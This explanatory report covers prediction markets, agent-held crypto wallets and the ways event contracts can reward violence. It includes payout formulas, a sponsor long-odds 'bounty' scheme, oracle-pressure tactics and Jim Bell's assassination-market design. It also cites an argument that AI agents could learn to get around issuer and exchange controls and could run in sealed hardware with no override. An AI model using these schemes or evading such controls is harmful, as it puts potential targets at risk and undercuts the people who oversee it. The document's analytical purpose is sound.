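# AI Agents with Crypto Wallets and Prediction Markets on Harmful Events

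## What are prediction markets and agent wallets?

In a prediction market, people trade contracts on whether something will happen, such as a candidate winning an election or a central bank cutting interest rates. Most trading is on sport, politics and cryptocurrency prices, but some venues have also taken bets on war and other violence. More recently, AI agents have started trading too. They can hold cryptocurrency and trade with it, in some cases without a person approving each step.

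### Event contracts and their prices

Traders buy and sell event contracts, which pay a fixed sum, usually $1, if a stated event happens and nothing if it does not. For example, a trader might pay $100 for 500 "yes" shares, at $0.20 each, in a contract on whether a government minister will leave office by 30 June. If the minister leaves by then, each share pays $1 and the trader collects $500. Otherwise, the trader loses the $100.

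One or more traders must take the other side of the bet, here by buying 500 "no" shares at $0.80 each, for $400. The two stakes add up to $500, exactly what the winning side will collect, so the company running the market has no money at stake in the outcome. Sportsbooks do, because they set the odds and act as the "house" against their customers, according to Contrary Research's *Are Prediction Markets Doomed to Fail?*, while traders on a prediction market bet against one another and the venue can earn its money from fees.

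The price of a "yes" share can be read as a probability because of how traders respond to it. If a trader thinks the event has probability *p*, a "yes" share is worth *p* dollars to them on average, so buying one at $0.20 brings an expected profit of *p* − 0.20. Buying a "no" share at $0.80 brings (1 − *p*) − 0.80, or 0.20 − *p*. Traders who put the chance above 20% therefore expect to profit by buying "yes", and those who put it lower expect to profit by buying "no". Their orders move the price until the two sides roughly balance. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the US federal regulator of derivatives, including event contracts, uses much the same reasoning in its proposed rule *Prediction Markets; Public Interest Determinations* (2026).

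The price is still a rough estimate of how likely traders think the event is. It gives more weight to people who bet more money, and one large order can move it a long way if few people are trading. Some buyers also want insurance more than profit. For example, a firm that could lose a contract if the minister leaves office may be willing to pay more for "yes" than it thinks the share is worth.

In the United States, a venue that offers event contracts to the general public must register with the CFTC, which registered the first such market in 2004. A registered exchange verifies its customers' identities, chooses which contracts to list, and settles them under its own rulebook. But the Special Rule lets the CFTC bar contracts on certain subjects, including assassination and war.

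### Following a bet on a blockchain

The trader could instead place the same bet on the offshore venue of Polymarket, one of the two companies that dominate the business. This venue runs on a blockchain, a ledger of transactions that many computers keep jointly, each with its own copy. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors* (Marino and Juels, 2025) explains that once enough of those computers have accepted an entry, nobody can erase or alter it, and that no bank or government intermediary can halt a payment. Anyone can inspect the ledger, but it lists addresses rather than names.

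Each address has a private key, a long secret number that the owner uses to sign transactions. A valid signature is the only proof of ownership the network requires, so anyone who has the key, including a thief, can spend the money. A wallet is the software or device that stores the key and signs with it. Many people prefer to have a company hold the key, an arrangement called a custodial wallet, which lets the company refuse to sign a transaction.

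The trader wants to bet in dollars, and the price of a cryptocurrency like bitcoin changes too much for it to substitute for them. Traders usually use a stablecoin instead, a crypto token whose issuer promises to keep it worth a fixed amount of ordinary money, normally $1. The trader can buy stablecoins at a crypto exchange, which in most countries must check the customer's identity. Stablecoins are an exception to the rule that nobody can interfere, because the large issuers can freeze the tokens held at a given address.

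Next the trader sends $100 in stablecoins to a smart contract, a program on a blockchain that holds funds and pays them out according to rules that usually no one can change. The other side sends $400. The smart contract locks up the $500 and issues 500 "yes" tokens and 500 "no" tokens, which serve as the shares. Either side can sell its tokens before June ends. If rumours of a resignation push "yes" to $0.60, the trader can sell the 500 "yes" tokens for $300.

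A smart contract, which is a program on a blockchain, cannot detect whether a minister has resigned. It relies on an oracle, a mechanism that supplies the outcome of an event and so determines who gets paid. For some questions, the oracle can be a data feed. When Polymarket runs a market on whether bitcoin will rise over a given hour, the smart contract compares two average prices from the same feed, which leaves no room for dispute. For resignations, deaths and air strikes, someone has to read the reports and judge what happened. Polymarket uses a system called UMA for these markets and describes the procedure in its documentation.

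Say the minister announces a resignation on 29 June that takes effect on 5 July, so it is unclear whether this counts as leaving office by 30 June. Anyone may propose an answer by posting a bond, typically $750, and somebody proposes "yes". For the next two hours, anyone may dispute that answer by posting a bond of the same size. If nobody does, the answer stands and the winners can redeem their tokens at once. Here a holder of "no" shares disputes it, which opens a second round with a new proposal. A dispute in that round sends the question to a vote. People first post evidence and arguments on Discord, a chat service, for 24 to 48 hours. Then holders of UMA's crypto token vote, which takes about 48 hours more. Polymarket may clarify the market's rules during this process, but it may not change the basic intent of the question. A disputed market takes four to six days from first proposal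 to final answer.

If the vote goes to "no", the "no" tokens redeem for $1 each and the trader's 500 "yes" tokens are worthless, even though the minister announced the resignation before the deadline. The payout depends on whether token holders vote that the event met the written rules. People in the industry know this is the weak point. The Defiant's *Augur Unveils Augur Lituus to Solve Prediction Markets' Biggest Unanswered Question* quotes a co-founder of the foundation behind a rival oracle: "Prediction markets are only as credible as their resolution process." The incentive to manipulate that process grows with the money at stake.

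### The venues and their size

A permissionless market runs on smart contracts, and anyone can use it without approval or proof of identity. Some designs also let anyone add event contracts on the same terms. Augur, which dates from 2016, was among the earliest. Its users wrote the questions, and no company decided who had won. *Prediction Markets*, an overview from the blockchain data firm Dune, lists Myriad, Limitless and Opinion as systems where anyone can create a market today. The largest venues are not permissionless, or are only partly so.

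Kalshi, the biggest prediction market, is a registered exchange. Sports made up 80% of its trading between July 2024 and spring 2026, and politics made up 4%, according to Pew Research Center's *Trading volume on prediction markets has soared in recent months*.

Polymarket has two venues, one in the US and one offshore. In 2022 the company settled federal charges that it had run an unregistered derivatives market, and it moved its business offshore. It later bought QCEX, a derivatives exchange with the necessary licence, and opened a US venue at the end of 2025, according to the Associated Press' *Polymarket is in a high-stakes race to win back trust* (2026). The CFTC regulates the US venue, which takes dollars and offers far fewer contracts, but not the offshore venue, which takes cryptocurrency. Politics, including geopolitics, accounts for about a third of the offshore venue's volume.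 Americans may not legally use the offshore venue, but many have got around the ban. *What We Learned About Prediction Markets From Robinhood’s Q3 Earnings* (Gouker, 2026) relayed a report in October that the CFTC had reopened an investigation into the matter.

Anyone with the money for a bond can help settle a market on the offshore venue, but the company still picks the questions. Todd Phillips of the Roosevelt Institute, a think tank, was therefore overstating a little when he told the Associated Press that the venue "is where anything goes".

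Hyperliquid, the newcomer, is a crypto exchange with its own blockchain. Since 29 August 2026 it has let outside firms list event contracts. According to Four Pillars, a crypto research firm, a firm must post a bond of 500,000 of Hyperliquid's own tokens, worth about $42.5 million at the time, and build each contract from one of seven templates. The validators, who run the computers that maintain the blockchain, approve the templates. They can also vote to confiscate part of the bond if a market is badly defined or wrongly settled, as The Defiant's *Hyperliquid to Open HIP-4 Prediction Markets Behind 500,000 HYPE Stake* reported when the company announced the plan. Hyperliquid calls this system permissionless, which seems inaccurate given these requirements. Nearly all the contracts so far concern asset prices, and none of the templates covers even sport.

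Monthly notional volume on prediction markets reached a record $123.6 billion in October 2026, 58% more than in September and more than in all of 2024 and 2025 combined. The figure comes from a16z crypto, a venture capital firm that invests in the sector, and was reported in Basis Desk's *Prediction Markets Hit Record $123.6B October Volume* (2026). Notional volume values every contract at the $1 it might pay, so the bet on the minister would add $500 to the total, although the buyer of "yes" put in only $100. It measures potential payouts rather than the cash traders paid, as ReadWrite's *Prediction Market Volume* (2026) points out, and it grows again each time a share changes hands. Open interest, the money still at stake in unsettled contracts, was much smaller, at about $1.6 billion in July 2026, according to a16z crypto's *Charts*.

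The most recent figures for each venue cover different periods. The figure for Polymarket's US venue comes from EconoTimes' *Polymarket Reports a $1.8 Billion Revenue Pace as U.S. Trading Climbs* (2026).

| Venue | Kind | Trading volume | Period | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kalshi | Registered exchange | About $142 billion | July to September 2026 | Gouker |
| Polymarket US | Registered exchange | About $14.8 billion | October 2026 | EconoTimes |
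| Polymarket, offshore | On a blockchain; company picks the questions | $9 billion | April 2026 | Pew Research Center |
| Hyperliquid event contracts | On a blockchain; outside firms list from templates | About $2.75 million a day | Around 1 September 2026 | Four Pillars |

About $68 billion of Kalshi's total, nearly half, came from parlays, which are bets that pay only if several things all happen. Parlays tend to be long shots that sell for a few cents, so counting each at $1 inflates the total. Even so, trading has grown. All CFTC-registered prediction markets together traded a little over $25 billion in 2025, and Polymarket's US venue alone has since traded more than half that amount in a month. Markets on subjects other than sport can be much smaller. *How the 2026 Midterms Played Out on Kalshi and Polymarket* (Radde, 2026) puts trading on the US midterm elections at $2.7 billion across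 the two platforms.

### AI agents with wallets

An AI agent is a system built on a language model that plans and uses software tools to pursue a goal it has been given. An agent told to make money on political markets can search the news, estimate the chance that the minister will resign, compare its estimate with the price, place an order, and check again an hour later, whereas a chatbot asked about the minister just writes a reply. The operator is the person or organisation that deploys the agent and gives it its goal and funds.

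Placing the order takes money, and cryptocurrency suits software unusually well. Banks open accounts for people and companies after checking who they are, whereas a blockchain address needs only a private key, which a program can generate in a fraction of a second. An agent wallet is a crypto account from which an AI agent can send payments and sign transactions, within any limits its operator sets. Marino and Juels list betting on blockchain prediction markets as one of the ways people already use such agents.

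Who controls the money in an agent's wallet depends mostly on where the key is kept. In the simplest arrangement, the key is stored on the machine that runs the agent. The agent can then spend everything in the account, and the operator, who also has the key, can shut the agent down or move the funds. Alternatively, a custodial company keeps the key and signs transactions at the agent's request. The company can cap the amounts, refuse a payment or close the account, and a court can order it to do so. The wallet can also be a smart contract with rules such as a daily spending limit, a list of approved recipients, or a temporary key that expires. Those limits hold however badly the agent behaves, provided it cannot change them.

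In the most extreme setup, a developer can run the agent inside sealed hardware that hides the agent's workings even from the machine's owner. Marino and Juels describe one such service on the Oasis blockchain network. If the hardware holds the only copy of the wallet's key and the developer has built in no override, there may be no one who can take the wallet away from the agent.

Even without the key, a stablecoin issuer can freeze the agent's tokens, and an exchange can refuse to convert them into ordinary money. But nobody can reverse a blockchain payment after the fact, as a bank often can with an ordinary one, and usually nobody can switch off a smart contract that an agent has set up or paid into. Marino and Juels conclude that access to cryptocurrency gives AI agents ways to do harm that access to ordinary money does not. Their position paper argues mainly from how the technology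 works rather than from measured damage, and they accept that issuers, exchanges and custodians can exert control at some points. They reply that determined users often get around those controls, and that agents could learn to do the same.

Some event contracts pay out when a person dies or an attack succeeds, and a trader who can cause the event can collect the payout. Does the danger grow when an AI agent can fund such a bet, place it and collect the winnings without human approval, and if so, who could stop it?

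## How can a bet become a payment for causing harm?

A trader who holds 500 "yes" shares in the minister's departure collects $500 if the minister goes, and so has a reason to want it to happen. Most traders can't influence the event or how the market settles, but for those who can, the bet can become a payment for causing harm.

A bet can become a payment for causing harm in four ways. A trader can cause the event and collect on the bet. A sponsor who wants the event can bet against it at long odds, so that whoever causes it wins the sponsor's money. A trader who learns of somebody else's plan can buy shares and keep quiet. And a trader can threaten or bribe the people who decide or report the outcome.

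### Causing the event

Suppose the trader works in the minister's office and could leak a damaging letter, which would raise the chance of a departure from 20% to 60%. Without the leak, the 500 shares are worth $100 on average. With it, they are worth $300. The leak is therefore worth $200 to the trader, who gains by leaking if the cost, including the risk of dismissal or prosecution, comes to less than that. More generally, a trader who holds *n* shares and can raise the event's probability from *q*₀ to *q*₁ at a cost *c* gains by acting if

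*n*(*q*₁ − *q*₀) > *c*.

For a violent act, *c* consists mostly of the expected punishment (the chance of getting caught multiplied by the severity of the sentence) and whatever it takes to overcome the person's conscience. For nearly everyone, this is far more than any market would pay, so the market doesn't affect their decision. Nor does it affect the decision of someone who was going to attack anyway, although it may help fund their next attack. The people to worry about are those in between, who might attack, but only for the money.

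In *Trading On A Rigged Game*, Chakraborty and Das show that a trader's position in a market can strongly influence what the trader does later. In their model, two people, Alice and Bob, can each trade once and then vote, and the outcome is the average of their votes. If Alice has pushed the price up, she always does better by voting for the event, whatever she privately believes and whatever Bob does. If Bob is also likely to trade, the two end up colluding, and the price carries no information about what either of them knew. Voting takes no effort and carries no risk in this model, so the model describes easy, low-risk acts much better than violent ones.

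Traders have influenced the outcomes of bets at little cost and on a large scale. On 12 February 2026, Polymarket launched a contract that paid $1 if the price of bitcoin was higher at the end of a five-minute window than at the start. Anyone with enough money could nudge that price by buying or selling bitcoin in the last few seconds. *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (Dai, Jia and Yu, 2026) found that after the launch, net order flow in the final ten seconds rose by about 50% on Binance, the largest crypto exchange. The price move then partly reversed within ten seconds, which suggests that the orders were not based on new information about bitcoin.

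Dai and colleagues then picked out the 10% of windows with the most unusual late trading. In normal windows, a side the market gave a 90% to 100% chance just before the close lost 1% of the time. In the selected windows, such a side lost 34% of the time when late trading ran against it. Over two months, 821 wallets made $8.2 million in the selected windows and broke even in all the others. The researchers chose these wallets by their profits, so the $8.2 million partly reflects that choice, but the pattern on Binance does not depend on how the wallets were chosen.

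In August Polymarket began settling the contract on an average price, and soon set the averaging period to the final 60 seconds. A ten-second push then moved the settlement price only a sixth as much, and the manipulation largely disappeared. In the condition above, Polymarket had reduced *q*₁ − *q*₀ and left *c* unchanged. The episode is good evidence that traders will quickly find a profitable act when it is cheap, but much weaker evidence about acts that carry a long prison sentence.

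### How market depth limits the payout

A trader cannot make *n* as large as they like, because the "yes" shares on sale at $0.02 soon run out. A market is deeper when a trader can buy more shares before the price moves far.

The logarithmic market scoring rule lets us calculate the limit exactly. The economist Robin Hanson described the rule in *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation* (2007). Under this rule, a program called an automated market maker always offers to trade and raises the price a little with each "yes" share it sells. Whoever sets up the market covers the program's losses. A number *b*, in dollars, sets the market's depth. Polymarket instead uses an order book, where traders post their own offers, but buying still raises the price because the cheapest offers are used up first.

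To push the price from *p* to *p*′, a trader has to buy *b* ln[*p*′(1 − *p*) / *p*(1 − *p*′)] shares, which cost *b* ln[(1 − *p*) / (1 − *p*′)]. If the event happens, each share pays $1 and the profit is *b* ln(*p*′/*p*), the formula that *A New Understanding of Prediction Markets Via No-Regret Learning* (2010) gives. Otherwise the trader loses the whole cost. With *b* = $10,000 and a starting price of $0.02, the amounts are roughly these:

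| Price pushed to | "Yes" shares bought | Cost | Profit if the event happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.05 | 9,500 | $300 | $9,200 |
| $0.50 | 38,900 | $6,700 | $32,200 |
| $0.90 | 60,900 | $22,800 | $38,100 |
| $0.99 | 84,900 | $45,900 | $39,000 |

The trader's profit stays below *b* ln(1/0.02), or about $39,100, however much they spend, because shares bought near $1 cost almost as much as they pay out. The limit is proportional to *b*, so in a market a hundred times as deep it would be about $3.9 million.

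These profits assume that the act is sure to succeed. If it has an even chance, the trader does best by pushing the price to $0.50, which brings $32,200 half the time and loses $6,700 the other half. The average gain is about $12,700 before subtracting *c*. The earlier condition left out the price of the shares because it applied to someone who already held them and meant to keep them. Someone who buys shares in order to act must also earn back what they paid for them.

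The table also shows why small bets worry critics. *Roll the bones*, a Crooked Timber blog post from December 2003, argued that terrorists could profit from small bets on unlikely targets without alerting anyone. It appeared months after the US Congress had stopped a Pentagon plan for a market on Middle Eastern politics and violence. A $300 bet in the example returns about thirty times the stake while leaving the price at $0.05. But the post adds that this works only if the market on that target is liquid enough. A contract on an obscure building would probably attract few sellers, and one on a famous person many more. The largest payouts may therefore be on the best-protected targets.

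### The sponsor's bet as a bounty

Market depth limits the payout because ordinary sellers want to make money, so they raise their prices or withdraw when somebody starts buying "yes" heavily. A sponsor who wants the event to happen is willing to lose money and can keep selling at the same price.

Suppose the sponsor offers a million "yes" shares at $0.02 each, which is the same as betting $980,000 on "no". The offer works as a bounty because anyone can buy all the shares for $20,000 without moving the price, and makes $980,000 if the event happens. That is 25 times the most that a trader could make from the market maker in the example above. Because the price stays at $0.02, the condition for someone who buys in order to act is *n*(*q*₁ − 0.02) > *c*, and *n* can be as large as the sponsor can afford.

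It is also a bounty that the sponsor pays only if the event happens. If nobody takes the offer, the sponsor can withdraw the money. If someone takes it and the event doesn't happen, the sponsor keeps the $20,000. The sponsor never has to meet the person who acts or know who it was. Jim Bell's mid-1990s essay "Assassination Politics" is based on a similar idea, that a killer can be paid with a prize for a correct prediction.

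The bet is a crude way to hire someone, though, because the money goes to whoever holds "yes" shares, and they may have had nothing to do with the event. If the target is ill and has a 3% chance of dying before the contract expires, a share at $0.02 is underpriced, and ordinary speculators may buy all the shares on offer before any would-be killer does. If the target then dies of the illness, the sponsor's money goes to the speculators.

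The bet is hard to police because it can look innocent. Someone who sincerely believes that the target will live would also bet on "no" at long odds, and so would a professional who sells long shots to people who overpay for them. The size of the order doesn't show which kind of bettor placed it. A sponsor isn't strictly necessary either, because a killer could also win the stakes of a thousand ordinary traders who bet that a politician will survive the year. Unlike a sponsor, though, those traders will probably raise their prices once somebody starts buying "yes".

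### Profiting from silence

Some people learn of an attack without taking part in it, such as a relative of the attacker or a supplier who guesses what an order is for. If such a person holds *n* shares, and warning the police would cut the chance of the attack from *q*₁ to *q*₀, the warning lowers their expected payout by *n*(*q*₁ − *q*₀). This is the same calculation as before, except that the "act" is now staying silent. Someone who stays silent may face only a bad conscience and the risk of prosecution for failing to report, so a much smaller payout could be enough to induce silence than to induce an attack.

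Supporters of prediction markets answer that the purchase is itself a kind of warning, because it moves the price. Hanson made this argument as part of his defence of the Pentagon market. *How manipulable are prediction markets?* (2025) notes that this market would not have let traders bet on where or when terrorists would strike. The logarithmic rule gives the argument some support, because a trader in the example cannot make $32,200 without pushing the public price to $0.50.

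But the price is still only $0.05 after the first $9,200. A rise from 2% to 5% is little help to the police, because it doesn't reveal who is planning the attack or how the buyer knows about it. A trader who wants the plan to succeed also has a reason to stop buying early. And if a sponsor offers to sell at $0.02, the price stays there until the offer runs out, although the trading volume would still be visible.

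### Pressure on the people who decide or report

If the event is someone's decision, such as a minister's decision to resign, a trader can threaten or bribe that person. A trader can also threaten or bribe the people who report the outcome, such as journalists, officials or the token holders who vote on a disputed market. If they report falsely, the contract can pay without the event happening. The condition still applies, with *q*₀ and *q*₁ now standing for the chance that the contract pays.

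The subject of the contract can therefore be harmless. A trader could threaten a minister's family to win a bet on whether the minister resigns, or threaten a meteorologist to win a bet on the weather. A ban on harmful-event contracts, those that pay if people are killed, attacked or otherwise seriously harmed, would not cover either bet. Sometimes the people who settle a market also have a stake in it. Chakraborty and Das point out that on Augur, the users who reported outcomes could also bet on them.

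*Belief Elicitation from Agents with Competing Incentives* (Wüthrich, York and Parkes, 2023) studies the related problem of how much money it takes to keep forecasters honest when they could gain by lying. For example, a city might ask experts how likely a flood is and spend money on barriers according to their average answer. A construction company that profits from each dollar spent may bribe the experts to exaggerate. To counter this, the city can pay the experts for accuracy once it knows whether the flood came. The paper shows that these payments can make bribery pointless, but only if the city's budget is large enough compared with what the company stands to gain. The budget must be larger if spending responds strongly to the forecasts, but can be smaller if there are more experts. If the experts have their own stake in the decision, no budget guarantees that all of them report honestly.

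The comparison with a prediction market is loose. Whether there was a flood eventually becomes clear, but a smart contract usually has nothing better than the reporters' own answer to check them against. In a yes-or-no contract with a close vote, a few changed answers can also move the whole pot. The model deals with bribes, which the company must pay for if they work, whereas a successful threat may cost the trader nothing. A reporter could therefore give in to a threat even if the fees are high enough to make bribery unprofitable.

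### Can the rules remove the incentive?

In *Prediction mechanisms that do not incentivize undesirable actions*, Shi, Conitzer and Guo (2009) asked whether it is possible to pay for forecasts without rewarding anyone for causing harm. They call a mechanism "principal-aligned" if it gives participants no incentive to harm the principal, the person or organisation that wants the forecasts. They found that such mechanisms exist but can be very expensive.

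Suppose a government pays experts to forecast an attack, using a standard formula called the quadratic scoring rule. An expert who reports a probability *r* receives $100 × [1 − (1 − *r*)²] if the attack happens and $100 × (1 − *r*²) if it does not. An expert who cannot affect the event earns the most on average by reporting what they really believe, which makes the rule "proper". But an expert who has reported 90% will get $99 if there is an attack and $19 if there is not, so an attack would earn them $80 more.

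The government can remove this incentive by promising every expert an extra $100 if no attack happens. The expert who reported 90% would then get $119 without an attack and $99 with one, and no forecast would pay more if an attack happened. The bonus does not distort the forecasts, because it is the same whatever the expert reports.

Every expert needs the bonus, which a market based on a scoring rule can't provide. In such a market, each trader receives the score for their own forecast minus the score for the previous one. Most of the payments cancel out, so with this formula the government pays at most $100 in total, however many traders there are. But the bonus would cancel out too, because each trader would be credited with $100 and charged $100. The government therefore has to pay each expert separately, and with 20 experts the total can reach $4,000.

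Shi and colleagues proved that no design avoids this problem in the worst case. With *n* participants, a principal-aligned mechanism can cost the principal on the order of *n* times as much as one that is not. They found a similar result both when the principal's wishes are uncertain and when participants can take only certain actions.

The approach works only if someone knows which outcome is worse and will pay to prevent it, and it doesn't protect against an expert who also has a bet elsewhere. An ordinary prediction market with no subsidy cannot be principal-aligned. In the market on the minister's departure, the total payout is $500 whichever side wins, so if some traders are better off when the minister stays, others must be better off when the minister goes.

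The incentive can sometimes be too weak to matter. *Incentive compatibility in prediction markets* (Di, Dimitrov and He, 2019) models two employees who bet on whether their own project will succeed while deciding each week how hard to work. If hard work has a large enough drawback or benefit in itself, within certain limits, both employees behave as they would without the market and trade honestly. If it has neither, the market can lead them to slack off and mislead each other. This fits the condition for causing an event, which is that a bet changes behaviour only when it outweighs the other consequences of acting. The result is reassuring about most people and most violent acts, but not about someone for whom *c* is unusually low.

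A limit on how much each person can trade keeps *n* small. Di and colleagues describe such a proposal by Huang and Shoham, aimed at traders with outside reasons to distort the price, but note that a trader who has reached the limit can't reveal everything they know. A forecast can also change the event itself. For example, a prediction of high inflation can make people buy early, which pushes prices up. Chan's *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (2022) shows that proper scoring rules can then reward experts for manipulating the world with their predictions, and constructs a simple class of rules that avoids the problem.

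### Do stocks and insurance already offer more?

People often object that anyone can already make money from violence, by betting against an airline's shares or by insuring a building and burning it down. They argue that if such crimes are rare with so much money on offer, there is little reason to worry about the smaller sums in prediction markets.

On 11 April 2017, Sergej W., a 28-year-old electrician, set off three bombs beside the team bus of Borussia Dortmund, a football club listed on the stock exchange, as the bus left the team's hotel for a Champions League match. He had bet against the club's shares by buying put options, which gain value when a share price falls. The options were worth about €26,000 according to The Local's *Dortmund team-bus bomber given 14-year jail sentence* and €44,000 according to Goal. Prosecutors said he hoped to make half a million euros.

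The bombs injured the defender Marc Bartra and a police officer. The bet failed because the share price rose after the attack, as Goal reported. Police arrested Sergej W. ten days later. According to Reuters' *Borussia Dortmund bus bomber gets 14-year prison sentence*, he told the court that he had wanted money and had not meant to hurt anyone, but the judge found that he had expected people to die. In November 2018 the court convicted him of 28 counts of attempted murder and sentenced him to 14 years in prison, as DW's *BVB bus attacker handed 14-year sentence* (2018) reported.

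The case partly supports the objection, because nobody could have made half a million euros in a prediction market like the one in the table. A trader who put $26,000 into it would make about $38,000 if the event happened.

An event contract ties the payout much more closely to an attack than a put option does, so *q*₁ − *q*₀ is larger. A put option pays if the share price falls, which an attack may not cause. A contract on whether someone would attack the team would have paid out as soon as the bombs went off, whatever happened to the shares. Event contracts can also cover people whose deaths would not move any share price, such as a judge or a local politician.

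Life insurance pays directly on a death, and people have killed for it. The law therefore usually requires the buyer to have an insurable interest, meaning that they would suffer a loss from the death. An insurer also knows who bought the policy and can investigate before it pays. A permissionless market doesn't require an insurable interest, and it has no insurer to identify the bettor or investigate before the payout.

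Hanson considers the objection in *Market Sabotage is Rare*, on his blog Overcoming Bias. He accepts that people have burned buildings and hurt others after buying insurance, but concludes that successful sabotage is "quite rare". In his view, it seems limited to people who can trade with their own money, do the harm themselves and feel fairly safe from detection. He expects even less of it in prediction markets, where less money is at stake. But he makes an exception for events that are far easier to influence than a company's value. A death or an attack can be such an event, since one person with a weapon can kill someone but will struggle to bring down a large firm's share price. His argument therefore works well for markets on elections or interest rates, but less well for contracts on harmful events. He also recommends ensuring that courts can obtain trading records, which is harder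 when the records contain only blockchain addresses.

Even if stock markets and prediction markets tempted people equally to cause harm, society would not have to accept both. Macey and Enriques (2026) point out that securities markets finance businesses and help households save for retirement, while prediction markets mainly offer the public information. They add that people who want to hedge a risk still mostly use options and futures, because prediction markets have too little liquidity. A stock market may be worth having even if it occasionally tempts someone to carry out a bombing. The information from a contract on one person's death would have to be valuable enough by itself to justify the risk.

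None of this evidence gives a reliable estimate of how often people commit violence for a market payout. The Dortmund bombing shows that it can happen, and the small number of known cases suggests that it is rare where the payout is indirect and the broker knows the customer. But known cases are a biased sample, since they leave out anyone who made money and escaped notice. The bitcoin contract is also a poor basis for an estimate, because the act cost little and carried little risk of prison. The rate that matters is the one for contracts that pay directly on a death or an attack, which can't be estimated from stock market cases.

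## What happened in past assassination and death markets?

An assassination market is a market or betting pool on when a named person will die, and its payout can reward a killer. People have bet on one another's deaths for centuries, but the idea of an online assassination market is about thirty years old, and for much of that time nobody had built one. No one is known to have killed a target to collect the money, but how reassuring that is depends on why there are no known cases.

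### Tim May and Jim Bell

In the early 1990s, a group of cryptographers and privacy campaigners called the cypherpunks used a mailing list to discuss what people would do with untraceable money, including paying for murder. The *Cyphernomicon* (1994), a long set of notes by the retired Intel engineer Timothy May, has a section on markets for contract killing and extortion. May expected people to pool money anonymously to have someone killed, and thought they would raise enough to target nearly anyone controversial. He had already debated the subject with Robin Hanson on another list.

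May called these markets "abhorrent", but he wasn't wholly against them. Reason's *Markets in Assassination?* (2018) quotes another passage, in which he wrote that most members of Congress had committed crimes that deserved death, and that he would "not be sorry" to see assassination markets deal with them. He accepted that some potential victims would die, but suggested precautions such as keeping their real names separate from their online pseudonyms and announcing that they never paid extortionists.

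These were notes rather than a design. Jim Bell, another former Intel engineer, supplied the design in *Assassination Politics*, an essay he posted online in ten parts from April 1995. In 1997, after people had begun to credit Bell with the whole idea, May complained that Bell was "a relative latecomer". His complaint seems fair, but Bell had worked out how to pay a killer whom nobody could identify.

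In Bell's scheme, an organisation would publish a list of names, mostly of government officials, with the total that anonymous donors had offered to whoever correctly predicted the date of each person's death. A "guesser" would send in a prediction with two layers of encryption. The organisation could open the outer layer, which contained a deposit in digital cash. Only the guesser had the key to the inner layer, which contained the name and the date, so the organisation couldn't warn the target and could truthfully say it knew nothing.

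If the person died on the predicted date, the guesser would send the key. The organisation would check the prediction and publish the prize in encrypted form, so that anyone could see it but only the guesser could unlock and spend it. The guesser would never have to give a name or claim responsibility for the death. If the date passed without a death, the guesser would lose the deposit and could keep the failed prediction secret.

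Bell included the deposit to discourage people from guessing at random. A 50-year-old expected to live another 30 years has about 10,000 days left, so a random date has roughly a 1 in 10,000 chance of being right. Bell suggested a deposit of perhaps a thousandth of the prize. He thought a hated official could attract $250,000 if one American in a thousand gave $1. The deposit would then be $250, while a random guess would be worth $25 on average. A killer who could choose the date would pay $250 for a prize of $250,000, which is like buying 250,000 "yes" shares from a sponsor at a tenth of a cent each.

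As with a sponsor's bet, the prize may go to someone who played no part in the death if the target is already dying. If a patient will probably die within the next 20 days, a guess at the day is worth about $12,500, far more than the $250 deposit.

Bell claimed that the scheme was probably legal for everyone except a guesser who was also the murderer. He argued that the donors were only offering a gift for a correct prediction, and that the organisation wouldn't know whether a crime had taken place. This defence is hard to take seriously because the same essay explains at length that the prize is meant to get officials killed.

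The scheme also depended on an organisation that nobody could force to keep its promises. Bell wanted to keep it poor so that suing it would be pointless, and he relied on published records of past payments to show guessers that it paid. But the first killer would have no such record to check, and the organisation could disappear with the donations. *Technical difficulties with AP* (1996), a post to the cypherpunks list, argued that payment was the critical part of the problem and was harder than Bell imagined. It also argued that some of the difficulties would give targets a defence and turn the scheme into something more like "Extortion Politics".

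The US government imprisoned Bell for other offenses, not for writing the essay. The essay had brought him to the attention of federal investigators, and tax officials found a printout of it in his car when they seized the vehicle in February 1997. That July he pleaded guilty to obstructing tax officials and using false Social Security numbers, and a judge later sentenced him to 11 months. He also admitted to collecting tax officials' home addresses and accepted responsibility for a stink-bomb attack on a tax office. He spent most of the 2000s in prison after he researched federal agents who were watching him, according to Harper's Magazine's *The dark world of online murder markets* (2020). No court convicted him of running an assassination market, and he doesn't appear to have built one. He couldn't have built one in 1995, because the untraceable digital cash he had read about in *Scientific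 American* was not in general use.

### The Pentagon's Policy Analysis Market

The next proposal came from the US government. In May 2001 the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's research arm, asked for proposals for markets that could help with its decisions. It funded Net Exchange, a small company in San Diego, to develop the Policy Analysis Market, which drew partly on Hanson's work. DARPA hoped that traders who knew something about the Middle East would reveal it through their bets.

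The market would have offered contracts on politics in several Middle Eastern countries, on how the United States was faring, and on special events that seemed pressing at the time. Traders could have combined several events in one contract, for example to bet that unrest in one country would follow a change of government in another. The developers tested three trading systems, and the two that allowed such combinations did better than the one that treated each event separately. The developers planned for about 10,000 users.

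The project's website showed sample trading screens as a faint backdrop to its text. The sample contracts covered events such as the assassination of the Palestinian leader Yasser Arafat, a North Korean missile attack and the overthrow of the king of Jordan. On 28 July 2003 two Democratic senators, Ron Wyden and Byron Dorgan, held a press conference about them. Wyden called the idea of a federal betting parlour on atrocities "ridiculous" and "grotesque", and Dorgan called it "unbelievably stupid". The Defense Department replied that markets were often better than expert opinion at bringing out hidden information, but it cancelled the project within a day, before anyone had placed a bet. John Poindexter, who ran the DARPA office responsible, left in August.

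Hanson replied that the senators had misdescribed the project. He wrote that the three examples took up less than 2% of the area of two sample screens, and that the developers had included them as colourful illustrations of miscellaneous items. The market was mainly about the region's broad politics. He is right about the proportions, but the developers had chosen an assassination as an example, and the special-event category was open-ended enough to allow one. Net Exchange seems to have accepted part of the criticism, because it ruled out contracts on violent events when it announced a private version that November.

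Hanson also doubted that terrorists would use such a market for profit. In a passage quoted by Reason, he wrote that he knew of no case in which anyone had made money by trading on their own attack. Some people had suspected that airline options helped to fund the attacks of 11 September 2001, and that whoever poisoned capsules of the painkiller Tylenol in 1982 had bet against the maker's shares. The Dortmund bomber later tried to profit from such a trade but failed.

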